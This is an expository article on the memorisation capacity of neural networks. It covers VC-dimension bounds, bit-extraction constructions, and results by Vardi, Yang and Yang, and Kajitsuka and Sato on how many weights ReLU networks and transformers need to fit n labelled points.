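A ReLU architecture can memorise every labelling of n points only if its number of weights W is at least a fixed power of n, even though each weight is a real number with infinitely many digits that could store labels. The architecture must be able to produce all 2ⁿ sign patterns on those points. The base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns it can produce is at most a polynomial in W times log n, and this bound must be at least n.

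If the upper bound on the VC-dimension were exponential in W, the same argument would give only W = Ω(log n). Some individual labellings need only on the order of log n weights. Bartlett and colleagues cite a network by Telgarsky (2016) with on the order of m weights that outputs 0 for even and 1 for odd numbers from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1. With m = 20, it labels more than a million points alternately, but a network of that size cannot produce most other labellings of those points, whatever its weights.

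No lower bound on the number of weights needed for memorisation can exceed order n when d is at most n, because the earlier construction, which projects the points onto a line and joins them with straight segments, uses only order n weights. If its n hidden neurons share one projection, the network uses d numbers for the direction, n thresholds and n output weights, matching the total of 2n + d that Yang and Yang cite from Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors. If the hidden neurons may not share the projection, a single neuron can compute it first, for a total of 3n + d + 2 weights, or about three million for a million points in 100 dimensions. The minimum number of weights for ReLU networks therefore lies between order √n and order n.

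### Exponential in the number of inputs

The lower bound on weights is polynomial in n, but it becomes exponential in d when the points are all of {0,1}ᵈ, the set of all n = 2ᵈ lists of d zeros and ones. An architecture that can compute every yes-or-no function of d bits shatters this set, so it needs W = Ω(2^(d/2)) weights, a bound that doubles with every two additional inputs. Ignoring the constant factor, this is 1,024 weights for the 1,048,576 points at d = 20, and about 10¹⁵ weights at d = 100.

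The same argument shows that approximating all functions of many variables takes many weights. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) considers functions on the cube [0,1]ᵈ whose derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in size. On a grid with N points per side, such a function can have a small smooth bump at any chosen subset of the Nᵈ points. The limit on the derivatives keeps the height of the bumps to order N^(−s). If a network can approximate every such function with an error ε well below that height, then thresholding its output, which takes one more weight, gives every pattern of present and absent bumps, so the network shatters the grid. The largest such grid has of order ε^(−d/s) points, and the square-root bound then gives at least of order ε^(−d/(2s)) weights.

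The constant in that result may depend on d, so the result alone does not prove exponential growth in d at a fixed accuracy. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* closes this gap with a lower bound of order (ε₀/ε)^(d/(2s)), where neither ε₀ nor the constant in front depends on d. *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) treats functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and finds that W must be at least of order (6ε)^(−d/2). For an error of 1/12 this is 2^(d/2), the same as for the bit lists.

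### Sine and sigmoid neurons

The exponent depends on the activation function. The one-weight sine classifier described earlier has infinite VC-dimension, so the inequality n ≤ VC-dimension holds for every n and gives no lower bound on size. The classifier still cannot memorise every dataset. Since sin(−θ) = −sin(θ), it cannot label both 1 and −1 positive.

Karpinski and Macintyre (1997) gave the first polynomial bound on the VC-dimension of networks of sigmoid neurons, whose activation function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. *Polynomial bounds for VC dimension of sigmoidal and general Pfaffian neural networks* shows that the VC-dimension is of order at most (WU)². The method covers a wider class of "Pfaffian" functions, which satisfy certain polynomial differential equations. The sigmoid belongs to this class because its slope is σ(1 − σ).

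Since U is at most W, the VC-dimension of a sigmoid network is O(W⁴), so memorising n points requires W = Ω(n^(1/4)). For a million points, that is about 32 weights, compared with 1,000 for ReLU. The sigmoid figure may be lower only because the upper bound on VC-dimension is loose. If the true limit were O(W²), sigmoid networks would also need on the order of √n weights.

### Transformers and the length of the input

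A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes a sequence of T tokens, such as words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and alternates between feed-forward and attention layers. Feed-forward layers apply the same small network at every position. Attention layers let each position collect information from others, using scores that determine how much each one contributes. Both kinds of layer use the same weights at every position, so the number of weights W does not grow with T.

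Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, study transformers with ReLU feed-forward layers and "hard" attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the highest score. For classifiers that give one yes-or-no answer per sequence, they prove that the VC-dimension is O(WL log(TW)). They also construct transformers whose VC-dimension is of order WL log(TW/L), so the upper bound is nearly tight. Memorising n sequences therefore requires

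W = Ω(n/(L log(Tn))).

With L = 10 and constants dropped, memorising a million sequences of 1,000 tokens takes at least on the order of 3,300 weights, and 2,500 if each sequence has a million tokens. A feedforward ReLU network needs on the order of 5,000, so even very long inputs lower the minimum only modestly.

The upper bound depends on the sequence length T through the comparison of scores. The proof extends the layer-by-layer count by splitting weight space according to the outcome of every comparison as well as the states of the ReLU neurons. There are about T²/2 pairs of scores to compare for each sequence, attention unit and position. With O(W) attention units and T positions, the comparisons add O(nWT³) polynomials per layer. The number of polynomials appears in the bound only inside a logarithm, so the factor T³ contributes a term of order WL log T.

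In the matching construction, the input sequence serves as a lookup table. With T = 1,025, the first 1,024 positions hold all possible lists of ten yes-or-no labels. For each group of ten examples, the weights store the address of the correct list. One attention step fetches the entry for a particular example, so one address supplies ten labels. With on the order of W groups of examples, a chain of L lookups gives on the order of WL log T labels in total.

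Practical transformers use softmax attention, which spreads attention over all positions with weights that depend exponentially on the scores. A softmax can easily reproduce a sigmoid, so the same difficulties arise as in sigmoid networks. The best upper bound on VC dimension that Yang and colleagues know of for softmax transformers is polynomial in T. The resulting lower bound on W shrinks by a power of T as sequences grow longer, whereas the hard-attention bound shrinks only by a factor logarithmic in T.

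## Constructions that shatter one chosen set of points

Counting arguments cap the VC-dimension of a ReLU network with W weights at order W², or at order WL log W for a network of depth L. Explicit constructions give particular networks that shatter sets nearly as large as these caps allow, so a sharper bound on VC-dimension could not raise the minimum size needed to memorise n points above order √n weights. Most of these constructions use bit extraction, which stores a long string of labels in the binary digits of one weight and uses later layers to read them.

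### Labels as binary digits

The points are pairs (j, i), as in the earlier network with a wide front and a thin tail. Now j runs from 1 to p and i from 1 to m, so n = pm. The i-th binary digit of aⱼ is again the label of (j, i), with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, but each aⱼ is now a single adjustable weight. Every string of m labels is the binary expansion of some number, so a network that outputs digit i of aⱼ on the input (j, i) can produce any labelling of the grid.

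Bartlett and colleagues present each pair to the network as a list of p + m zeros and ones. A single 1 among the first p coordinates marks j, and a single 1 among the last m marks i. In a small case with p = 3 and m = 4, the twelve labels might be these:

| j | Labels of (j, 1) to (j, 4) | aⱼ in binary | aⱼ in decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.0110 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.1011 | 0.6875 |
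| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0625 |

For the pair (2, 3), the input is (0, 1, 0) followed by (0, 0, 1, 0). The first layer is a single neuron with weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ on the first three coordinates. It outputs 0·0.375 + 1·0.6875 + 0·0.0625 = 0.6875, which is a₂.

The following layers peel off the digits from the left. The first binary digit of a number c between 0 and 1 is 1 exactly when c is at least ½. Doubling c and subtracting that digit leaves a number made of the remaining digits, and the next layers repeat the step on it:

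| Step | c | Digit | 2c − digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6875 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The last layers return the third digit. For each position, a ReLU neuron adds the input coordinate for that position to the digit there and subtracts 1, so its output is 1 only if both are 1. The coordinates 0, 0, 1, 0 and the digits 1, 0, 1, 1 give 0, 0, 1, 0. These sum to 1, the label of (2, 3).

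A new labelling changes only a₁, a₂ and a₃. Each can take 16 values, so there are 16³ = 4,096 settings, one for each of the 2¹² labellings of the twelve points.

### Reading a digit with ReLU neurons

The first digit of c jumps from 0 to 1 at c = ½, but the output of a ReLU network varies continuously with its input. The network only has to be right at the values of c that actually occur, however. With four digits these are multiples of 1/16, and two neurons are enough:

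digit = max(0, 16c − 7) − max(0, 16c − 8).

At c = 11/16 the formula gives 4 − 3 = 1, and at c = 6/16 it gives 0. It rises from 0 to 1 between 7/16 and 8/16. Nagler (2026) points out in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* that with m digits the same rise has to fit into a gap of 2⁻ᵐ, so its slope is at least 2ᵐ.

Storing the same zeros and ones as digits in base 3 avoids the steep slope. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* introduced base 3 to bit extraction. The string 1011 becomes 1/3 + 1/27 + 1/81 = 31/81. Because the digit 2 never occurs, a number that starts with 0 is at most 1/6, and one that starts with 1 is at least 1/3. The formula max(0, 6c − 1) − max(0, 6c − 2) therefore gives the first digit of c for strings of any length, and 3c minus that digit gives the remainder. Starting from 31/81, the remainders are 12/81, 36/81, 27/81 and 0, and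 the digits are again 1, 0, 1, 1. The stored number still has to take 2ᵐ different values, so it needs m digits.

### 320,000 points with 6,402 weights

Bartlett and colleagues count p + 32m + 2 weights and 5m + 3 layers in a complete network of this kind that stores p numbers of m digits each and reads them one digit at a time. (Their theorem writes n for p.) Each digit takes 32 weights, 28 to extract it and 4 to check whether it is the requested one.

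With p = 3,200 and m = 100, the network has 6,402 weights and 503 layers, and it shatters 3,200 × 100 = 320,000 points. That is about 50 points per weight, whereas a single threshold unit shatters one point per weight. Of the 6,402 weights, 3,200 hold the labels and the rest are the same for every labelling.

The layer-by-layer counting formula gives this architecture an upper bound of about 61 million points, roughly 190 times as many as the construction shatters. The two results agree on how the VC-dimension grows with W and L, but its actual value could lie anywhere between them.

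The theorem concerns only one set of 320,000 points. Each input encodes j and i directly, so the network does not have to compute which stored number belongs to a point. To memorise an arbitrary dataset, a network needs additional parts that compute j and i from each point.

Each stored number also has 100 binary digits, about twice as many as a standard 64-bit floating-point number holds. Together, the 3,200 numbers contain exactly one bit for each of the 320,000 labels. The digit extractors in this version use a ramp of width 2⁻¹⁰², so some of their weights are as large as 5 × 10³⁰.

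### From W log W to W²

Researchers had often conjectured that a network of step-function neurons has a VC-dimension of order W, as a single threshold unit does. Maass disproved this in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (1994) by building, for every power of two q, a three-layer network with at most 17q² connections that shatters q²·log₂q points. That number of points is of order W log W, which matches the upper bound for step functions.

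Step-function neurons cannot pass a stored number on to later layers, so Maass stored the labels differently. The points are triples (s, t, i), with s and t running from 1 to q and i from 1 to log₂q. Each pair (s, t) then has a string of log₂q labels, and there are q possible strings. Suppose that for a fixed t the q values of s all have different strings. Each string then belongs to exactly one s, which the network stores as a weight. When the input is (s, t), two neurons per string test whether s is at least, and at most, the stored value, and both tests succeed only for the string that belongs to s.

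In a general labelling, several values of s may share a string. Maass therefore writes each string as the digit-by-digit exclusive or of two strings, chosen so that the tables they come from have no repetitions. In total, 8q² connections encode the labels, and each of their weights needs at most order log q bits.

The number of points first exceeds the number of connections at q = 2¹⁷, where the network has about 275 billion connections.

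Networks that combine step functions with linear neurons, which output their weighted sum unchanged, can have a VC-dimension of order W². Linear neurons alone give order W, and step functions alone give order W log W. Koiran and Sontag proved the W² result in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, which settled an open problem that Maass had posed. They adapted a construction by Goldberg and Jerrum, who had shown that programs running for t steps on real numbers can have a VC-dimension of order t².

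The network of Koiran and Sontag takes just two inputs, the numbers j and i. It selects aⱼ with a staircase function,

a₁ + (a₂ − a₁)·step(j − 1.5) + (a₃ − a₂)·step(j − 2.5) + …,

and then extracts the digits as in the example above. With p = m, it has 19m − 13 weights and shatters m² pairs, so 18,987 weights shatter a million points. On any finite set of inputs, two ReLU neurons can replace each step function, so the order W² carries over to ReLU networks.

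Koiran and Sontag shattered two other sets. One is the whole numbers from 0 to m² − 1, which the network divides by m to get j as the quotient and i as the remainder. The other is the set of all lists of 2k bits, where the first k bits encode j and the last k encode i. With k = 10, about 19,500 weights are enough to compute any yes-or-no function of 20 bits. For d input bits, the VC bound is of order 2^(d/2), or about 1,000 weights when d = 20, ignoring constants, so its exponent is right for this set.

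The construction also works for sigmoid networks, because a sigmoid is almost a step function when its input weights are very large and almost linear on a very short stretch of its curve. Sigmoid networks can therefore reach a VC-dimension of order W², although the best upper bound is of order W⁴.

### Fewer layers and more digits per layer

The network of Koiran and Sontag gets deeper as it grows because it reads m digits one after another. Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir studied networks with a limited number of layers. Their version, also made of step functions and linear neurons, reads m digits in 2m layers and shatters pm points with p + 10m − 7 weights. With ten layers it reads five digits, so it shatters 25,000 points with 5,000 stored numbers and 43 further weights. In general, the VC-dimension is at least about WL/4, provided W is at least 10L − 14. The upper bound, of order WL log W,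 is larger by a logarithmic factor.

Bartlett and colleagues recovered most of that factor by reading r binary digits in one step. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into 2ʳ equal intervals and give each interval a small subnetwork that outputs 1 if the number lies inside it. For r = 2, the number 0.6875 lies in the third of four intervals, so its first two binary digits are 1 and 0. The remainder, 4 × 0.6875 − 2 = 0.75, lies in the fourth interval, so the last two digits are 1 and 1.

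One step costs (11 + r)·2ʳ + 2r + 2 weights, which is 28 for one digit, 58 for two and 120 for three. Reading more digits at once therefore lengthens the stored numbers but leaves fewer weights for storing them. With 6,402 weights and 173 layers, which allow 34 steps, the best choice is two digits:

| Digits per step | Stored numbers | Digits in each | Points shattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,312 | 34 | 180,608 |
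| 2 | 4,156 | 68 | 282,608 |
| 3 | 1,912 | 102 | 195,024 |

The best r grows with the number of weights per layer. Bartlett and colleagues set r to half of log₂(W/L), so each step needs only on the order of √(W/L) subnetworks. This leaves most of the weights for storing numbers, and the VC-dimension is Ω(WL log(W/L)).

About two decades earlier, Sakurai stated a lower bound of a similar form in *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks*, with the number of neurons in place of W inside the logarithm. Sakurai only outlined the proof, which relies on neurons that multiply, something ReLU neurons can do only approximately.

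In the construction of Bartlett and colleagues, most of the weights sit in the first layer, but layers of equal width also work. In a fully connected network of width w and depth L, Nagler stores on the order of w²L numbers, spread over the layers, and reads on the order of L log w digits from each. This gives a total of order w²L² log w digits, or WL log w, since W is about w²L. According to *Neural Network Approximation*, even ReLU networks with a single input and eleven neurons per layer have a VC-dimension of order L², which is the same as order W² when the width is fixed.

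### Why a sharper count cannot improve on √n

In the network that reads one digit at a time, doubling both p and m roughly doubles the number of weights and quadruples the number of points. For a given number of weights, the network shatters the most points when about half of the weights are stored numbers, that is, when p = 32m. It then has W = 64m + 2 weights and shatters 32m² points, or about W²/128.

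No upper bound on VC-dimension in terms of W alone can therefore fall below about W²/128, so the VC argument cannot show that memorising n points takes more than about 11.3·√n weights. For a million points, p = 5,650 and m = 177 give a network with 11,316 weights and 888 layers, and no refinement of the counting argument can prove that more weights are necessary. The explicit bound for fully connected networks shows that at least 354 are necessary. Better counting could narrow this gap but not change the exponent ½.

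The same holds at a given depth. As long as L stays below a power of W such as W^0.99, log(W/L) and log W are of the same order, so the upper and lower bounds on the VC-dimension are too. For a million points and ten layers, the VC argument therefore can't give a lower bound on W above order n/(L log n), even with a sharper proof.

The upper bound in terms of neurons, of order WU, is also tight up to a constant factor. With one digit per step, the network has 13m + 2 neurons, so it shatters about WU/13 points when p is much larger than m.

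### The limit on reading digits

Longer stored numbers would hold more labels, but a network of a given size can extract only a limited number of digits. Multiplying aⱼ by 2ᵐ gives a whole number x between 0 and 2ᵐ − 1, and the last digit of aⱼ is x mod 2. This digit alternates between 0 and 1 as x runs through its range, so the output of a network that computes it must cross ½ at least 2ᵐ − 1 times.

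The output of a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of the single number x, and each linear segment crosses the level ½ at most once, so the network needs about 2ᵐ segments. Adding two functions with k₁ and k₂ segments gives a function with at most k₁ + k₂ segments, and applying max(0, ·) at most doubles the number. One layer of w neurons therefore multiplies the number of segments by at most 2w. For L layers of width w, a lemma in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) gives an upper bound of 2^(L−1)·w^L segments.

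In this formula, width is the base and depth is the exponent. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) calls this contrast between adding and composing functions an early sign of the benefits of depth. The standard example is the hat function, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that the hat function takes two ReLU neurons, and that applying it m times in a row gives a sawtooth with 2ᵐ segments from a network of size proportional to m.

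Telgarsky's network, mentioned earlier, uses this sawtooth to compute x mod 2, which is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. The three-bit number 5 is entered as 5/8, and applying the hat function three times gives 0.75, 0.5 and 1, so 5 is odd. For 6 the values are 0.5, 1 and 0, so 6 is even. For 20-bit numbers, twenty layers of two neurons are enough, while a single hidden layer would need more than a million neurons.

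Depth raises the limit but doesn't remove it. The bound on sign changes mentioned earlier allows about 9.6 million for five hidden layers of ten neurons, so such a network can read the last digit of numbers with at most 23 digits. Bartlett and colleagues express the limit in terms of W and L by counting the paths from the input to the output, of which there are at most (2W/L)^L. For a ReLU network that computes x mod 2 on all m-digit numbers, they obtain

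m ≤ L·log₂(26W/L).

A network with W weights and L layers can store at most W numbers and read only O(L log(W/L)) digits from each. Bit extraction can therefore shatter at most on the order of WL log(W/L) points, and the construction achieves this up to a constant factor. The constant may be large. With 6,402 weights and 503 layers, the upper bound allows 4,210 digits per number, and the construction reads 100.

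A different code for the labels would not avoid this limit. Suppose a single number stores m labels in some arbitrary way. Each of the 2ᵐ possible label strings has its own place on the number line, and neighbouring strings differ in at least one label. At least one label therefore changes (2ᵐ − 1)/m times or more along the line, and reading it takes about that many segments. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about m − log₂m, so the limit on m stays of the same order. To shatter more points, a network would have to spread each label over several weights instead of storing it in one. For ReLU networks, the upper bound implies that this could gain at most a logarithmic factor.

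## Constructions that memorise every well-separated dataset

The networks that shatter one chosen set receive the address (j, i) of each label as their input. A network that memorises an arbitrary dataset, such as a million photographs, has to compute each label from the coordinates alone, and suitable weights have to exist for every dataset that the separation δ allows. This increases the number of weights by only a logarithmic factor, so about √n are still enough. The older constructions for arbitrary points use order n weights.

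### Few neurons but order n weights

Baum's construction of 1988 handles d points at a time by marking a thin strip around a hyperplane that contains them. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* adapts it to ReLU neurons and arbitrary real labels. Write u·x for the sum of the coordinates of x, weighted by the numbers in u. The building block is a pair of ReLU neurons with almost identical weights,

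[max(0, (u + hv)·x − t) − max(0, u·x − t)] / h,

where t is a threshold and h is a very small number. If u·x is above t, the two terms differ by h(v·x), so the pair outputs v·x. If u·x is below t, both terms are zero. Subtracting a second pair with a slightly higher threshold leaves a function that equals v·x inside a thin strip and 0 outside it. The strip contains d points of the dataset, and since v has d coordinates, one can solve for a v that gives all d points their labels.

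Four neurons therefore handle d points, so the whole network needs 4⌈n/d⌉ neurons for n points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This assumes that no hyperplane contains more than d of the points. A million points in 1,000 dimensions take 4,000 neurons with about 1,000 weights each, or about four million weights in total.

Thin strips also need steep neurons. A network's total steepness can be measured as the sum, over its neurons, of the length of the weight vector times the size of the output weight. For random points on a sphere with random labels of ±1, this network's total is at least of order n²/√d. For some datasets, every network with one hidden layer that fits the labels even roughly has a total of at least order √n. A different network nearly reaches that minimum, but it fits the labels only approximately.

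A second hidden layer reduces the number of neurons needed, even when the points have few dimensions. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2019) shows that two hidden layers of 2√n neurons each can fit any real labels between −1 and 1 at any n distinct points, however the points are arranged. The construction gives every point its own combination of active neurons, so each neuron is used for about √n/2 points on average. For a million points in 100 dimensions, the network has 4,000 neurons and 4.2 million weights, most of them between the two hidden layers. The paper also proves that the number of neurons cannot be much smaller at this depth. With two hidden layers of 706 neurons each, the output has too few straight pieces to fit a million labels that alternate along a line.

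Memorising n points with arbitrary real labels requires at least on the order of n weights. The labels can vary independently, and Yang and Yang explain that a network with fewer than n weights cannot fit every combination of them. Smaller networks are possible only if the labels come from a finite set of C classes and the points are some minimum distance apart.

### Folding the line to reach order n^(2/3)

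*Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* gives the first construction that memorises any n well-separated points with fewer than order n weights. It measures separation by the ratio Δ between the largest and the smallest distance in the dataset, and the size of the network depends on Δ only through its logarithm. Real images are well separated by this measure. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, two different images are at least 1 apart, and log₂Δ is below 17 for ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs.

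The construction projects the points onto a line and scales the line so that each point falls into its own interval of length 1, or cell. There are order n²Δ√d cells, nearly all of them empty. A digit-reading network could store a label for each of V cells, empty or not, with order √V weights. With n² cells or more, that would take at least order n weights, which is no improvement on simpler constructions, so the network has to shorten the line first.

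The construction shortens the line by folding it. Each fold cuts the line at cell T, slides the upper part by s cells and lays it over the lower part, so that an upper point at x moves to (x + s) mod T. Each pair of one lower and one upper point rules out one value of s, the one that would put both in the same cell. There are at most n²/4 such pairs, so a suitable s exists whenever T is larger than n²/4. A layer of three neurons performs the fold and halves the number of cells. Repeating this about log₂(Δ√d) times reduces the line to around n²/4 cells.

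Beyond that, a single shift no longer avoids every collision, so the network has to move different stretches of the line by different amounts. Halving a line of K cells then takes order n²/K neurons. Shortening the line to V cells therefore takes order n²/V weights, and storing V labels takes order √V. These two weight counts are equal at V = n^(4/3), where each is n^(2/3). For a million points, the network stores labels for 100 million cells, 99% of them empty, and uses 10,000 weights for each task, ignoring constants.

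The paper calculates that, with constants included, 0.7 million weights are enough to memorise a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4.5 million are enough for the 15.8 million labelled image regions of the Open Images dataset. A network only three neurons wide can memorise n data points with order n^(2/3) weights.

### Storing the positions as well as the labels

Vardi and colleagues avoid the empty cells by storing each point's position next to its label. Their network has width 12. Its first part projects the points, the second looks up stored data and the third unpacks it.

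**Projection.** A random direction shortens the distance between two given points by a factor of more than n²√(πd/8) with a probability of at most about 1.3/n². There are fewer than n²/2 pairs of points, so with a probability above one third the direction does this to none of them. Some direction therefore keeps every pair apart. Scaling the result gives n positions on a line, at least 2 apart and between 0 and R, where

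R = 10n²√(πd)/δ

for points in the unit ball. One neuron computes the projection with d + 1 weights. This is the only place where the dimension matters, and any network that uses all d inputs needs at least d weights.

**Look-up.** Sort the positions and cut the list into blocks of consecutive points. For each block, write the whole-number parts of the positions in binary, one after another, as a single long integer. Do the same with the labels. Suppose six points have the positions 3.2, 7.9, 10.4, 15.1, 18.6 and 21.0 and the labels 2, 1, 3, 1, 3 and 2. With two blocks, five binary digits per position and two per label, the stored integers are these:

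| Block | Whole-number positions | Position integer | Labels | Label integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 7, 10 | 00011 00111 01010 | 2, 1, 3 | 10 01 11 |
| 2 | 15, 18, 21 | 01111 10010 10101 | 1, 3, 2 | 01 11 10 |

The network processes the blocks one at a time. For each block, a few neurons output 1 if the input lies in that block's stretch of the line and 0 if it lies in another's. Multiplying this output by the block's integers and summing over all blocks gives the integers of the block that contains the input. The gaps of at least 2 leave room between blocks for the ReLU neurons' output to change from 0 to 1. For the input 18.6, the look-up passes on 18.6 and the two integers of block 2.

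The last part goes through the block's points in order. For each one, it reads the stored position and label by bit extraction, checks whether the input lies within the unit interval starting at that position, and adds the label to a running total if it does.

| Stored position | Is 18.6 between it and the next whole number? | Stored label | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | no | 1 | 0 |
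| 18 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| 21 | no | 2 | 0 |

The output is 3, the label of the fifth point. The positions are at least 2 apart, so exactly one stored position matches each point of the dataset.

To read the digits, the network keeps two copies of each integer, one shifted by slightly more than the other, and repeatedly applies the hat function to both. The copy with the larger shift has the larger value on a rising slope and the smaller value on a falling slope. The next digit is 1 exactly when the slope is falling, so the network can find it by comparing the copies.

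### Why the stored positions matter

The network of Vardi and colleagues compares the input with every position in the block and returns the label beside the one that matches. It never computes the input's place in the block. In an arbitrary dataset, that place depends on where all the other points lie, and computing it directly would take a function with about n bends at arbitrary locations.

Changing the dataset therefore changes only the projection direction, the block boundaries and the stored integers. The wiring stays the same, as it must for one architecture to memorise every separated dataset.

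The separation δ determines the number of binary digits needed for each position, r = ⌈log₂R⌉. Halving δ adds one digit per position, so r stays of order log n as long as 1/δ is at most polynomial in n. If δ is much smaller, each position needs so many digits that the saving disappears.

With m blocks, the look-up takes about 3m layers. Unpacking a block of n/m points takes about 3r layers per point, or 3rn/m in total, if labels are no longer than positions. Vardi and colleagues balance the two by choosing m = √(n log n). If 1/δ and C are at most polynomial in n and d is at most of order √n, the network then has order √(n log n) weights. The lower bound from the VC-dimension is of order √n, so memorising every separated dataset needs at most a factor of order √(log n) more weights than shattering a single set.

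Take a million points in 100 dimensions with δ = 0.01 and two classes. Each projected point's position needs 54 binary digits, and the points form about 4,465 blocks of 224. The deep network has about 50,000 layers and, if adjacent layers are fully connected, 7.8 million weights. The simple network that joins the projected points with straight segments has three million. But the simple network's size grows in proportion to n, so for a billion points it needs three billion weights, while the deep one needs about 283 million. Vardi and colleagues chose a simple proof over small constants, and they conjecture that a width of 3 would suffice.

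The construction also covers numerical labels if a small error is acceptable. Dividing the range of labels into steps of size ε gives about 1/ε classes, and the number of weights depends on the number of classes only through its logarithm.

### Trading depth for width

Networks used in practice have far fewer than 50,000 layers. To get a depth of about L, Vardi and colleagues split the dataset into n/L² subsets of L² points each and build one narrow network per subset. Each narrow network outputs 0 for points in other subsets, because none of its stored positions matches them. Placing the narrow networks side by side and adding their outputs gives a network of width about n/L² with Õ(n/L) weights. This matches the depth-dependent lower bound, n/(L log n), up to logarithmic factors.

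This count relies on the narrow networks having no connections to one another. For a million points and L = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the construction uses 100 narrow networks with 10,000 weights in total. A fully connected network of the same width and depth would have a million weights.

Yang and Yang remove this inefficiency. They prove that for a fixed input dimension, fully connected networks can memorise every separated dataset with

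w²L² log w = O(n(log(1/δ) + log C)).

The width is therefore about (√n)/L. In the example it falls from 100 to 10, and a fully connected network of width 10 and depth 100 has about 10,000 weights.

Their network has the same three parts but makes the last two wider. A network of width w and depth L can produce any function on a line with order w²L bends, so a wide look-up part needs fewer layers to find the right block. The unpacking part reads g points of the block at once instead of one at a time. Reading g points in the r layers that one point takes requires a width of order 2^g. A network of width w can therefore read order log w points at once, which gives the factor log w in the formula.

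Yang and Yang give explicit sizes, so the table can compare the shapes for a billion points in 100 dimensions with δ = 0.01 and two classes. A position then takes 74 binary digits.

| Network | Width | Depth | Weights if fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | 12 | 1.8 million | 283 million |
| Yang and Yang, g = 1 | 22 | 832,525 | 421 million |
| Yang and Yang, g = 4 | 170 | 32,110 | 933 million |
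| Yang and Yang, g = 6 | 578 | 7,393 | 2.5 billion |
| Straight segments | 1 billion | 3 | 3 billion |

Moving from g = 1 to g = 6 makes the network more than 100 times shallower and about six times larger. The saving over straight segments is already small at 7,393 layers. The orders of growth imply a saving at any large depth, but the constants raise the depth at which it appears.

Yang and Yang choose the block size according to both r and n. At constant width, their networks have depth of order √(nr), compared with r√(n/log n) for Vardi and colleagues. The two bounds have the same order when r is of order log n, and the newer one is smaller when positions need many more digits.

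### Transformers

Kajitsuka and Sato extend the result to transformers. Their dataset has n sequences of T tokens, with one label per sequence, as when a language model predicts the next word. They prove that a transformer with width 14, depth Õ(√n) and a single attention layer can memorise any such dataset, provided that the vectors representing different tokens are at least δ apart and that T, C and 1/δ are at most polynomial in n.

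The number of weights a transformer needs hardly depends on the length of the sequences, because it applies the same d weights at every position. A feedforward network needs dT weights just to take in a whole sequence of T tokens with d numbers each, which is 100,000 weights when T = 1,000 and d = 100.

The first feedforward part turns each token into a single number, and the attention layer averages these numbers over the sequence. This average serves as an identifier for the sequence and, combined with the last token, gives a position on a line. A second feedforward part then finds the label by the method of Vardi and colleagues. Averaging ignores the order of the tokens, so two sequences that contain the same tokens in a different order and end in the same token must have the same label.

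The identifiers have to differ between sequences, and at most n − 1 tokens are enough to tell the sequences apart. The dataset may contain as many as nT different tokens, and storing a number for each would take order √(nT) weights. The n − 1 tokens can be chosen one at a time, starting with all sequences in one group. Each new token is one that occurs more often in one sequence of a group than in another, so counting it splits that group. After at most n − 1 tokens, every sequence is alone. The network stores numbers for these tokens only and outputs 0 for all others. If the numbers are chosen like the random direction in the projection above, the n averages stay apart.

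Kajitsuka and Sato also ran experiments on two real datasets and a random one, and found that a single attention layer that only averages was enough to memorise the data. A transformer that stores one vector for each possible token in a vocabulary table needs additional weights in proportion to the vocabulary's size.

If each of the nT tokens in n sequences of length T has its own label, Õ(√(nT)) weights suffice. For a million sequences of 1,000 tokens, this is about 32,000 weights, compared with 1,000 when each sequence has a single label, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof treats each token in turn as if it were the last. The bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors for hard attention, but whether it is optimal for softmax attention is an open question.

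### Finding such weights by training

These theorems state that suitable weights exist, and their proofs compute the weights directly from the dataset by sorting the projected points and writing out their digits. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can find a memorising solution with far fewer than n weights.

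Gradient descent may be unable to find weights that store one binary digit per label. In such a weight, the label of the 100th point in a block is the 100th digit, so the network's output for that point switches between the two labels about 2¹⁰⁰ times as the weight moves through its range. The effect of a small adjustment therefore gives almost no information about where the right value lies.

Theorems about training exist for larger networks. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* reviews early results in which the number of neurons is a large power of n, and later work by Amit Daniely that lowers it to order n/d for random data, which is still order n weights. Yun and colleagues prove that training that starts within a small distance ε of a memorising solution quickly reaches a point with an error of order ε⁴. They don't show how training would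 get that close.

Experiments support part of the theory. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* reports training five image classifiers, each with about 50,000 weights, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The deeper and narrower the network, the more training images it classified correctly. But networks with only 5 channels (the counterpart of width in image networks) failed to memorise the images, whereas networks with 15 channels classified more than 99% of them correctly. The theorem guarantees that a width of 3 is enough, and the paper attributes the discrepancy to the training method.

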